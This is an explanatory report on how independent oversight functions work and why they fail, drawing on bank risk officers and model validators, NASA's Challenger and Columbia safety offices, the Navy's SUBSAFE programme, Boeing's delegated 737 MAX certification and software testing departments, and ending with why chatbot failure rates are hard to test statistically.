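Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, found no evidence that either risk oversight role required by Dodd-Frank changed how risky banks were. They describe their method in *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023). They first used difference-in-differences to compare banks that had to create the roles with banks of the required size that already had them. They then compared banks just above the $10 billion threshold with banks just below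 it, which should be alike apart from the rule. Too few banks were near $50 billion to do the same for risk officers.

They ran 120 versions of the analysis with several measures of risk. Risk fell significantly in 3% of them, about as often as expected by chance, rose significantly in 14%, and did not change significantly in the rest. An earlier version of the paper, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019), found that banks became less risky after the law passed, but that the new roles did not explain the drop in risk.

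This result need not contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's. A law can make a bank appoint a risk officer, but it cannot easily make the bank pay her well or take her advice, and half of the index's components reflect that kind of standing (her rank and the two measures of her pay). Balasubramanyan and colleagues also raise the possibility that banks with no risk officer before 2010 treated the new post as a nuisance. Their sample ends in 2018, so it doesn't cover the new risk officers in a crisis, which is when Ellul and Yerramilli found the largest benefits. Still, the Dodd-Frank study handles the selection effect better than the other two studies, and it is a reason not to expect much from a job title alone.

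### The empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served mainly technology and life science companies, failed in March 2023. It had about $212 billion in assets, far more than the $50 billion at which Dodd-Frank called for a chief risk officer. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), the bank began talks with its chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, about her departure early in 2022. She gave up the role on 29 April, moved to a non-executive job that included helping to find her successor, and left the bank in October. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) reports that her successor, Kim Olson, took over in December, while Fortune (2023) puts the appointment in January 2023. Either way, the post was vacant for at least seven months.

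In a year when SVB had no risk officer for months, its board's risk committee met 18 times, more than double its earlier number, according to the trade publication Banking Dive. The extra meetings may have reflected the directors' alarm, or simply the work that fell to them while the post was empty. SVB would still have scored well on committee activity, since the average committee in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample met about five times a year. By Aebi and colleagues' estimates, 18 meetings should also have been an excellent sign. In March 2023 depositors withdrew about $42 billion in 44 hours, and the bank collapsed.

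Most of the danger at SVB predated the vacancy in its risk officer post. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when it still had a risk officer, and put much of the new money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. The vacancy may have made it harder for the bank to respond in 2022. In its April review of the failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) named the board's and managers' failure to manage the bank's risks as the first of four causes. It also faulted its own supervisors for being slow to see the bank's weaknesses and doing too little about those they found. According to the review, one SVB director had told supervisors in 2022 that controls always lag growth.

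### Model validators and effective challenge

Banks also employ model validators, who check the bank's mathematical models, such as one that estimates how likely a borrower is to default. Their work is the closest banking parallel to checking an AI model. The Risk Management Index has no component for model validators, so none of the studies above can show whether they reduce losses.

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this work. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, adopted it in 2017. Its main principle is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get someone to fix them. The regulators held that this depends on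 three things:

- **Incentives.** Validators should have reason to find faults. This is more likely if they work separately from the developers, and if their pay and the company's culture do not punish them for bad news.
- **Competence.** They need enough technical knowledge to understand the model and criticise it.
- **Influence.** They need explicit authority, standing in the company and support from senior managers, so that someone acts on what they find.

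A validator who lacks incentive, competence or influence may achieve little. Someone who helped build a model may understand it perfectly but not want to find its faults. The expert testers who felt that something was off about OpenAI's GPT-4o update were competent but lacked the influence to stop the launch.

Validators mainly do three things. They first examine whether the model's design and assumptions suit its purpose, then monitor whether it still works as customers and markets change, and compare its predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year. About 200 should default, and chance would usually move that number by only about 14 either way. If 300 default, either the model is wrong or the economy has changed. The bank might then adjust the model, rebuild it, or manually add a margin to its estimates.

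A bank learns within a known period whether a loan has defaulted, so it can test a credit model's predictions against the outcome. A chatbot is much harder to test this way because much of the harm it might do goes unrecorded.

### What replaced the 2011 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the change and withdrew several related documents.

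The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, now in force, keeps the principle of effective challenge. The regulators still want objective experts with the right knowledge, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. But incentives are no longer a listed condition, and appear mainly as an example of a conflict of interest between developers and validators. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, compares the new guidance with the old and finds that it plays down the earlier detail on reporting lines, pay and the authority to challenge. The regulators now hold that good validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff.

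This gives banks more freedom, but it also removes some of the protection for validators. Validators most need a separate boss and secure pay when a model is profitable, because that is when a rigorous review is most likely to be unwelcome. The studies of risk officers give some support to this worry, although they did not cover validators.

Banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If a business need is urgent, they can use it sooner, provided they give more attention to its limitations and consider controls such as limits on its use. Internal auditors check whether the bank's validation process is rigorous, but generally do not repeat the validators' work. Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the seller keeps the code and data secret. If assessing a model's theory is impractical, validators can use interpretability measures or compare its results with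 those of other models.

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The regulators excluded generative AI (which produces text or images) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some independence) from the guidance because both are new and changing quickly. The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a neural network that scores loan applications, but not a chatbot that discusses the decision with the applicant. For the excluded systems, the regulators tell banks to rely on their own risk management. A commentary in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to work out many of the hardest questions themselves. In April the regulators also said they would soon ask for information on how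 banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

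## Safety offices at NASA and in-house certification engineers at Boeing

Silicon Valley Bank left its chief risk officer post empty for months, but an organisation can also fill every safety post and still be poorly protected. NASA had safety offices at its headquarters and space centres when it lost the Space Shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. Boeing had employees legally authorised to check the 737 MAX on the government's behalf before two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019.

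### The silent safety programme

Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it. NASA's *Power to Explore*, a history of the agency's Marshall Space Flight Center, describes the argument the night before. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, warned that cold weather could harden the rings and cause a disaster. Thiokol's executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay.

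The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Nobody had thought to invite them to the teleconference about the cold weather, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown included no safety representative.

The safety staff's place in the organisation partly explains this. Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety and quality staff reported to the supervisors who prepared the Shuttles for launch. So the safety staff at neither centre had managerial independence. At headquarters, the chief engineer was responsible for safety overall and had a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the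 Shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

Information also failed to reach people who needed it. In 1983 the Shuttle programme's managers at Johnson Space Center stopped requiring Marshall and the other project offices to report most of their safety problems. Johnson's director of safety had proposed the change in order to streamline the paperwork. After later finding severe O-ring damage, Marshall placed a launch constraint on the boosters, a formal judgement that the problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Marshall did not tell the programme's managers about the constraint.

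The safety staff also neglected work that was clearly their job. In the Shuttle's first nine flights, inspectors found one damaged O-ring of the type that failed on Challenger. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such damage. The likely cause was a leak test at higher pressure, which blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, told the commission that his staff had the figures but never assembled them. If they had, he said, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Marshall had been cutting these staff while the number of flights rose, apparently because managers thought routine flights needed less checking.

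The commission concluded that an effective safety organisation could have prevented the accident. This is more plausible for the missing analysis of O-ring damage than for the failure to invite a safety officer to the teleconference. A chart of the damage would have given the worried engineers better evidence months before the launch. A safety officer who had no power to stop the launch might have been one more person for the managers to overrule.

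### Columbia's last flight

The Rogers Commission asked NASA to create a safety office that reported to the head of the agency and had direct authority over safety staff across the agency. NASA created the office in July 1986. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), its chief never received that authority, and the safety staff at the space centres still depended on the programmes for money. The General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it.

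By 2003 the Shuttle programme was buying safety services from NASA's centres, so its budget helped determine how much checking it received. One division chief at Johnson Space Center advised the programme on safety and also ran the pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own work. In 2002 a task force had warned that NASA had no independent safety function able to halt a mission, and had proposed that such a function hold one of "three keys" to each launch.

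On 16 January 2003, 81.9 seconds after Columbia's launch, a piece of insulating foam fell from the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to assess the damage. The engineers had a computer model for this, Crater, but the foam was 400 times larger than the objects in the model's database. They wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

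Requests for photographs reached NASA's managers by three routes. Analysts who had studied the launch film asked a Shuttle manager, Wayne Hale. A contractor's manager asked Lambert Austin, who was responsible for integrating the Shuttle's systems. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, emailed his superiors in the engineering department on the sixth day of the flight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thinks his route weakened his request, because the programme's managers took it for something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed.

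On the seventh day Hale asked the Defense Department to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, then asked several managers, but never the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for the images. They all said no, and she stopped the effort. NASA made and withdrew its request within 90 minutes.

The engineers learned that managers would seek photographs only for a "mandatory need". When the board later asked what this meant, most of them shrugged. They needed the photographs to prove that the damage was dangerous, but managers wanted that proof before requesting any. Rocha wrote an email that called the decision "bordering on irresponsible" and mentioned the NASA posters urging staff to speak up about anything unsafe. He showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

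The safety staff had better access than in 1986. They had people on the Debris Assessment Team, on the Mission Management Team and in the room where the mission's technical problems were evaluated, but those people were largely silent. A safety manager at headquarters raised the possibility of getting images from the military with two colleagues, including Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, who said he would leave the matter to the Shuttle's managers.

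On the ninth day, the engineers concluded that their analysis, despite its gaps, did not show a danger to the flight. The Mission Management Team heard a short spoken summary and asked no technical questions. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

Inviting the safety staff to meetings had not been enough, because they had no means of doing detailed analyses of their own. They could only endorse the programme's analysis or argue against people who knew more than they did.

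### A technical authority

The Columbia board's main remedy was to change who could approve exceptions. The Shuttle's designers had not expected foam to hit the vehicle, and a foam strike violated its design specification. Foam fell anyway, the Shuttles returned safely, and managers and engineers gradually began to treat the strikes as normal. The programme could accept them because it controlled both the schedule and the technical requirements. In 2003 it listed 4,222 components whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them (77%). More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed for ten years.

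The board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each Shuttle was ready to launch. No one else would be able to grant a waiver. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

A programme under a technical authority needs the authority's consent to continue with a known departure from its requirements, whereas an ordinary safety office has to persuade the programme to stop. With a technical authority in place, a manager who wanted to launch after an earlier foam strike would have needed its consent even if no safety officer had objected.

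The board had "no confidence" that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone could be relied on for more than a few years, Warwick reports in the aviation magazine Flight International. According to BTW Media, NASA created independent engineering capacity after the accident, and an outside task group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. When Discovery flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off another part of the tank, and NASA stopped flying again to redesign it.

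NASA soon replaced its first version of the technical authority with the one it uses today, which has three branches for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health. Their staff are funded from outside the projects they check and can take a disagreement up to the head of the agency.

The Shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without losing a crew, until NASA retired it in 2011. That is weak evidence for the reforms. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already about two in three:

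(1 − 2/113)²² ≈ 0.68

Private companies now build and operate some of the spacecraft that carry NASA's astronauts, so NASA often has to exercise its authority through a contract. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule developed thruster faults on its first flight with a crew, and NASA brought it home without them. Charlie Precourt of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA, later cited Starliner as a case in which the contract's structure affected how NASA governed safety, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings. He asked for a clear government technical authority.

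### The Navy's submarines

The Columbia board borrowed much of its remedy from the US Navy. In April 1963 the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Rear Admiral Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that one or more brazed pipe joints had probably burst and flooded the engine room. The submarine had about 3,000 such joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. At its last overhaul, the shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. It found 14% substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the joints were bad.

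Within two months the Navy had set up SUBSAFE, a programme with the narrow aim of keeping water out of submarines and making sure they can surface if it gets in. The Navy certifies each submarine before its sea trials and again before normal service, based on signed records of every relevant weld, part and test. It will not certify work without these records, however well the shipyard did it. The official who signs must also confirm that the offices involved agree, and must discuss and resolve any dissent.

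The Navy gives three offices the duties that NASA had largely combined.

| Duty | Navy submarines | Space Shuttle in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and schedule | Programme manager | Shuttle programme |
| Technical standards and waivers | Technical authority | Shuttle programme |
| Checking compliance | Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office | Safety staff who depended largely on the programme for money |

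Leaders of the separate naval programme that runs the submarines' reactors also ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, they have to do the critical examination themselves. This practice would have changed Columbia's management meetings.

The Navy's non-combat submarine losses fell sharply after it introduced SUBSAFE. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003, but it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE-certified, and Sullivan said the programme would probably not have prevented its loss. The Navy also lost no certified submarine at sea in the two decades after he spoke.

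The fall from 13 to one is too large to be chance, but other changes might explain part of it. The earlier average includes the primitive submarines of the 1910s and 1920s, and the Navy later improved its submarine designs, training and navigation.

The Navy's safety record is also hard to attribute to the separation of offices in particular. The Navy made its safety and quality office independent only in September 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine. Reviews around that time found that success had made people complacent and that they had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The early record therefore owes more to strict requirements and audits than to the full three-way division. The independent office may have stopped a decline before it led to the loss of a submarine, but counting losses could not show this.

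The Columbia board's other comparison, with the Aerospace Corporation, is weaker. The corporation is a non-profit that independently verifies that the US Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. The board credited it with reducing the failure rate to 2.9%, against 14.6% for commercial launches. But the figures came from a briefing at the corporation's own forum, and the two groups of launches may have differed in their rockets, budgets and experience. The gap may be partly a selection effect, like the one between workplaces with and without certified safety systems.

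David Robinson, formerly of OpenAI, has urged AI companies to borrow from nuclear power and aviation. They would find SUBSAFE's division of duties easier to copy than its requirements, because a pipe joint can be checked against a known standard and few properties of a chatbot are as easy to define.

### The problem with studying accidents

Commissions investigate disasters, so their reports describe many safety staff who failed. Commissions don't investigate when a quality engineer spots a bad seal and a manager replaces it. To estimate how often safety staff succeed, a researcher would also need to count those cases and the warnings that managers ignored without harm resulting.

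The Shuttle flew safely on 111 of its first 113 missions, although the inquiries into both accidents condemned NASA's safety organisation. The accident reports would lead a reader to think that the arrangement usually ended in disaster, while the flight record could easily have led a NASA manager in 2002 to think that it worked.

Accident reports also lack a comparison group. If nine out of ten large engineering programmes paid their safety staff out of project budgets, finding the same practice at NASA would barely help explain why Columbia was lost, because most programmes without accidents would share it. The Columbia board did look at safer organisations, but it chose them because they were safe.

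Weak safety offices appear more often in later accident reports partly because investigators had learned to look for them. A comparison of three reports in a NASA history volume (2006) shows the explanations widening over time. Investigators of the Apollo fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967, blamed poor engineering alone. The Rogers Commission added schedule pressure and a weak safety system. The Columbia board gave the organisation still more weight, partly at the urging of Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who had written a book on Challenger.

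Even so, Columbia alone shows that a safety office with seats in the right meetings does not guarantee that anyone will raise an alarm. The criticism of the funding is also stronger than most made in hindsight, because auditors made it 13 years before the accident. They did not predict a disaster, though, and outside reviewers who issue many warnings will sometimes be right.

### Boeing's employees who work for the regulator

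The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, does not have enough staff to check every part of a new airliner. Congress has let it delegate some of this work since the 1920s, and a 2005 rule allowed it to delegate to whole organisations. Boeing received such an authorisation in 2009. More than 1,000 Boeing employees now belong to the unit that does this work.

When Boeing changes a flight control, its design engineers prepare evidence that the change meets federal safety rules. The FAA either reviews the evidence itself or leaves the decision to Boeing's in-house certification unit. If the unit decides, one of its members examines the analysis, may witness the tests, and then either finds that the design complies or refuses to make that finding. FAA staff oversee the unit as a whole. While making the decision, the unit member represents the FAA and must by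 law act independently of Boeing, although Boeing still pays her and decides whether to promote her.

The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor. During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far the software could move the horizontal tail each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

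The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's certification work on it independently. Information had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that did not talk to one another. The panel had no objection to delegation, provided that the regulator stays involved. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some of Boeing's delegated employees had raised concerns inside the company but never passed them to the FAA. Unlike Rocha, these employees had a legal route around their managers.

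Congress ordered a review of delegation in 2020 (Associated Press, 2024). The review panel began work in March 2023. It interviewed more than 250 people, most at Boeing and some at the FAA, and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. Its findings appeared in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel could learn how the job worked on ordinary days because it was not trying to explain a particular accident.

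By then Boeing had made changes. In 2021 it separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business divisions, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom unit members could consult about pressure. The panel judged that these steps had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation without removing them. It found several remaining weaknesses:

- Managers could still retaliate through pay and through the rankings that decide whom to send on unpaid leave.
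- A unit member's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the annual audit of her work for the FAA.
- Some engineers had a new supervisor on paper but still answered to the old one.
- Some unit members said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or moved them to work they had not asked for.

Boeing could not show the panel any measure of whether its reforms were working. It had a confidential reporting system, but many employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, who in some cases might have to investigate the complaint. Safety also carried little weight in executives' pay, with product safety accounting for about 4% of the annual bonus awarded for 2022.

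FAA staff described cases in which their managers made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit member and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member who resists her employer needs the regulator's support, so a company that can settle a dispute with the regulator's managers has another way to override her objections.

The panel did not report how many unit members had suffered retaliation, or how often a unit member had successfully blocked something. It examined only Boeing, so it had no similar manufacturer for comparison. Some interviewees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded.

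The panel reported a month after a section of fuselage blew off a 737 MAX in flight, which gave its findings more urgency. It gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan, but the head of the FAA cut this to 90 days, according to Senator Cantwell's office (2024). The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations in September, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

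Boeing has since regained some of its powers. The FAA renewed the company's delegated authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025 it also let Boeing resume certifying some individual 737 MAX and 787 jets as safe to fly, a power it had taken away for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors issue these certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA cited its review of Boeing's production quality, which is a separate issue from whether unit members can now refuse their managers without retaliation.

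## Software testing departments and their independence

Aircraft makers and space agencies need checkers who can act before launch, because a mistake may kill people before anyone can correct it. Most software companies can correct a mistake within hours or days. Many have closed their testing departments and made developers test their own work.

Software needs several kinds of test. A unit test checks one small piece of code, while an end-to-end test does what a user would do, such as placing an order. Regression tests check that a new version has not broken something that used to work. In exploratory testing, a person tries the product without a script and looks for faults that nobody thought of. A company can leave all this to its developers, put testers in each product team, or run a separate test department with its own managers. A separate department has managerial independence, but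 developers may wait weeks to hear about a fault, and by then they have built more code on top of it.

### Microsoft merges two jobs

Until around 2014, Microsoft commonly had one tester for every two developers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Microsoft does Quality Assurance (QA)*, by a former employee, describes a 2012 team that built Skype for the Xbox One console. The team had 12 developers and six testers. The testers had their own lead and were responsible for all the testing.

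In July 2014 Microsoft's new chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that with cloud software it often made sense for developers to test and fix bugs themselves, according to HeraldNet's *CEO outlines new vision for Microsoft*. That summer Microsoft laid off many of its Windows testers and merged the developer and tester jobs into one, called software engineer. InfoQ's *DevOps Lessons Learned at Microsoft Engineering*, by a Microsoft employee, explains that the company wanted to reduce the delays when developers handed work to testers. It reports better quality and happier engineers, but gives no figures for faults.

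Microsoft wrote in *Windows 10 Quality approach for a complex ecosystem* (2018) that it had moved basic functional testing of Windows to developers but kept separate teams for end-to-end validation. It also relied more on data from users' machines, volunteers who install early versions, and gradual releases that it could pause. Redmond Channel Partner (2018) notes that Microsoft had also cut its subcontracted testers.

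In October 2018 Microsoft withdrew a Windows 10 update that deleted some users' files. An opinion piece, The Register's *Memo to Microsoft* (2018), blamed the deletions on the loss of Microsoft's testers and urged the company to bring them back. It argued that the volunteer testers were mostly enthusiasts, who did not represent Microsoft's business customers. Microsoft replied that calls and chats to customer service had fallen steadily for three years while the number of Windows 10 machines grew, and that its previous update had the highest user rating of any Windows 10 version.

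Both sides could be right. Call volumes mostly reflect common faults, so a rare fault barely changes them even if it destroys someone's files. Windows 10 had over 700 million active devices, so a fault on one device in 10,000 would affect over 70,000 of them. Microsoft acknowledged that it needed to get better at detecting serious problems that few people report, and had recently started letting users rate the severity of a fault. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update had a similar weakness, because it measured what most users liked.

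The Windows case can't show how much the testers contributed, because Microsoft changed its testing, its release schedule and its use of volunteers within a few years, and there is no version of Windows that kept its testers to compare. Complaints have continued since the layoffs, and almost 12 years later Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), an open letter to the volunteers, promised improvements.

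### Surveys of software teams

The best-known evidence against separate testing departments comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that Google now runs. Its researchers survey software professionals about their own teams and look for practices associated with good delivery performance. They measure performance by how often a team releases, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure, and how quickly the team recovers.

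The programme's early results appeared in *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim. Packt's *Shift left testing with test automation* cites the book's finding that automated tests are not associated with faster engineering when a QA department or an outside firm creates and maintains them. DORA's *Test automation* reports better performance where developers are mainly responsible for the tests and can easily fix failures.

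DORA gives two reasons for having developers write and maintain automated tests. When a developer's change breaks tests that another group owns, everyone has to wait for that group to repair them. Developers who never write tests also tend to write code that is hard to test. DORA still recommends keeping testers for exploratory and usability testing, and suggests that they pair with developers on the automated tests.

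This is good evidence about how to release software quickly and steadily, but weaker evidence about safety. The surveys rely on what people say about their own teams, and a well-run team may be better at everything, including writing its own tests. The *Accelerate* result is a lack of correlation, which does not show that separate testers made anything worse. A count of failed releases gives the same weight to a shopping page that would not load and a program that deleted people's photographs.

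*Quality Experience* (Prechelt, Schmeisky and Zieris, 2016) draws on interviews with and observation of three teams building parts of commercial web portals, one with separate testers and two without. The teams without testers released often, watched how people used the product and felt responsible for fixing it. The paper concludes that handovers to testers seemed to hamper this feedback more than they improved quality, but only for products with a modular design and a suitable purpose. A web portal meets both conditions, but a team building a flight control system could not learn from its mistakes in this way.

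### What the organisation chart predicts

Two studies inside Microsoft used company records instead of opinions. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, asked whether the way people working on a piece of code are organized predicts its failures. They examined 3,404 binaries (compiled components) from Windows Vista, totaling more than 50 million lines of code.

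The researchers described the people behind each binary with eight measures, including how many engineers had edited it, how many of those had left the company, and how many separate parts of the organisation had each made more than 10% of the edits. They fitted a statistical model to a random two thirds of the binaries and used it to predict which of the rest would be failure-prone in the first six months after release. They repeated this 50 times with different random splits, and also built models from five traditional kinds of measure.

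| Basis of the prediction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational structure | 86.2% | 84.0% |
| Amount of change to the code | 78.6% | 79.9% |
| Complexity of the code | 79.3% | 66.0% |
| Dependencies between components | 74.4% | 69.9% |
| Share of the code that tests had run | 83.8% | 54.4% |
| Bugs found before release | 73.8% | 62.9% |

Precision is the share of flagged binaries that were failure-prone, and recall is the share of failure-prone binaries that the model flagged. For every 100 failure-prone binaries, the organisational model would correctly flag 84 and wrongly flag about 13 others. The model based on test coverage would wrongly flag about 11 but miss 46 of the 100.

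Nagappan and colleagues found that a manager could better predict where Vista would fail from the organisation chart than from the number of bugs testers had found. This does not show that the organisation's structure caused the failures. Important, difficult components may attract engineers from many groups and also fail more often, in which case reorganising the engineers would not fix them. The study's eight organisational measures also cover who edited the code but not who tested it. Microsoft used separate testers throughout when it built Vista, so the study could not compare them with teams that merged development and testing. The study supports clear ownership of code, which a company can have with or without a test department.

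In *The Impact of Test Ownership and Team Structure*, Herzig and Nagappan (2014) studied suites of automated tests that Windows code had to pass before it could move towards the main version. They measured how far apart the engineers who owned each suite's tests were in the management hierarchy. Suites whose owners were closer found somewhat more bugs per run (the correlation with the median distance between owners was −0.38) and raised fewer false alarms. Suites whose owners were further apart found more bugs in total, probably because they included more tests or ran more often.

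These correlations are modest, and they don't support merging testing with development. Testers who share a manager are close to one another in the organisation, even if they are far from the developers. The result is a reason not to have many departments each contribute a few tests while nobody looks after the whole suite.

### Separation that grows with danger

Standards for dangerous systems require more separation between testers and developers as the harm a fault could do increases. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. A function that operates continuously must average less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours at level 1, and less than one per 100 million hours at level 4.

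An assessor must then judge whether the system is safe enough, and the standard sets a minimum level of independence between the assessor and the people who did the work.

| Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | An independent person |
| 2 | An independent person, or an independent department in harder cases |
| 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation in harder cases |
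| 4 | An independent organisation |

An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment, but may share a manager with those who do. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work, and an independent organisation has its own management and resources. Assessment is harder if the company has little experience with similar designs, or if the system is unusually complex or uses new technology. Many AI products would meet several of these conditions.

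Most requirements in DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, are objectives, such as showing that the code matches the design. The standard marks the objectives that a company must meet "with independence".

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
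| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

In verification, independence means only that someone other than the author does the checking, and a software tool can sometimes take that person's place. In quality assurance, it also means having the authority to make sure problems are corrected. At levels C and D, which cover less dangerous software, only the quality assurance objectives require independence. Developers may therefore test their own code, but someone with authority must still check that they followed the plan.

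Both standards depend on someone judging the danger correctly at the start and revising that judgement later. Boeing made MCAS four times more powerful during the development of the 737 MAX, and its regulator learned of the change piecemeal.

American nuclear regulators concentrate on pressure from managers. Appendix B to Part 50 of the federal nuclear regulations, which dates from 1970, covers the parts of a power plant that prevent or limit accidents. It requires quality assurance staff to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations", according to the text reproduced on CustomsMobile. They must also be free to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that someone has carried them out. The rule allows different organisational structures, since a small supplier and a large power company need different ones, but it gives quality assurance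 staff direct access to managers senior enough to act. NASA's safety staff lacked this protection in 1986 and 2003, because the people responsible for the Shuttle's schedule also influenced their work or their funding.

NASA also makes separation depend on danger. *SWE-141* requires independent verification and validation of the software in the agency's highest category of projects, and in the next category if the payload falls into one of the two top risk classes. A central budget pays for this checking, so a project cannot cut off its own checkers' funding. In fiscal year 2014, however, the budget covered only 13 of the 17 projects the agency chose, according to the inspector general's report *NASA’s Independent Verification and Validation Program*. The other four had to accept the risk or reduce it in another way.

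Few studies have measured how much such separation helps. In the early 1980s NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory assigned independent checkers to two medium-sized flight dynamics projects and compared those projects with two similar earlier ones on productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the checkers did not improve the process or the product. Two projects on each side are far too few to settle the matter, since one unusually good programmer could hide the difference. Page, in *Methodology Evaluation*, also presents the work as a test on a single class of application. The standards therefore rest mostly on engineers' judgement and the lessons of accidents, which is reasonable for disasters too rare to measure.

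### Why AI strains ordinary testing

A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, so a tester can expect a test that passes once to pass again. A chatbot usually picks its words partly at random, and small changes in a question can change the answer. QA staff therefore have to treat each test result as a sample and estimate a failure rate.

Suppose testers put *n* independent questions to a model and find no failures. The highest failure rate *p* that still fits this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, comes from:

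(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 clean answers, the true failure rate could still be 3 in 1,000. For a product with 10 million conversations a day, that would mean 30,000 failures a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean answers. Even this assumes that their questions resemble those of real users, which are hard to predict.

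Chance also makes versions harder to compare. If one model solves 91% of 500 problems and the next solves 92%, the 1-point gain is smaller than the typical random error in either score, about 1.2 points.

Someone also has to decide what failure rate is acceptable. For a conventional program, the requirement might be that a payment goes through. For a chatbot, it might be that the model encourages a suicidal user to self-harm in less than some very small fraction of conversations. Choosing that rate means judging how much harm the company will tolerate, and a tester who checks products against stated requirements has no basis for choosing it.

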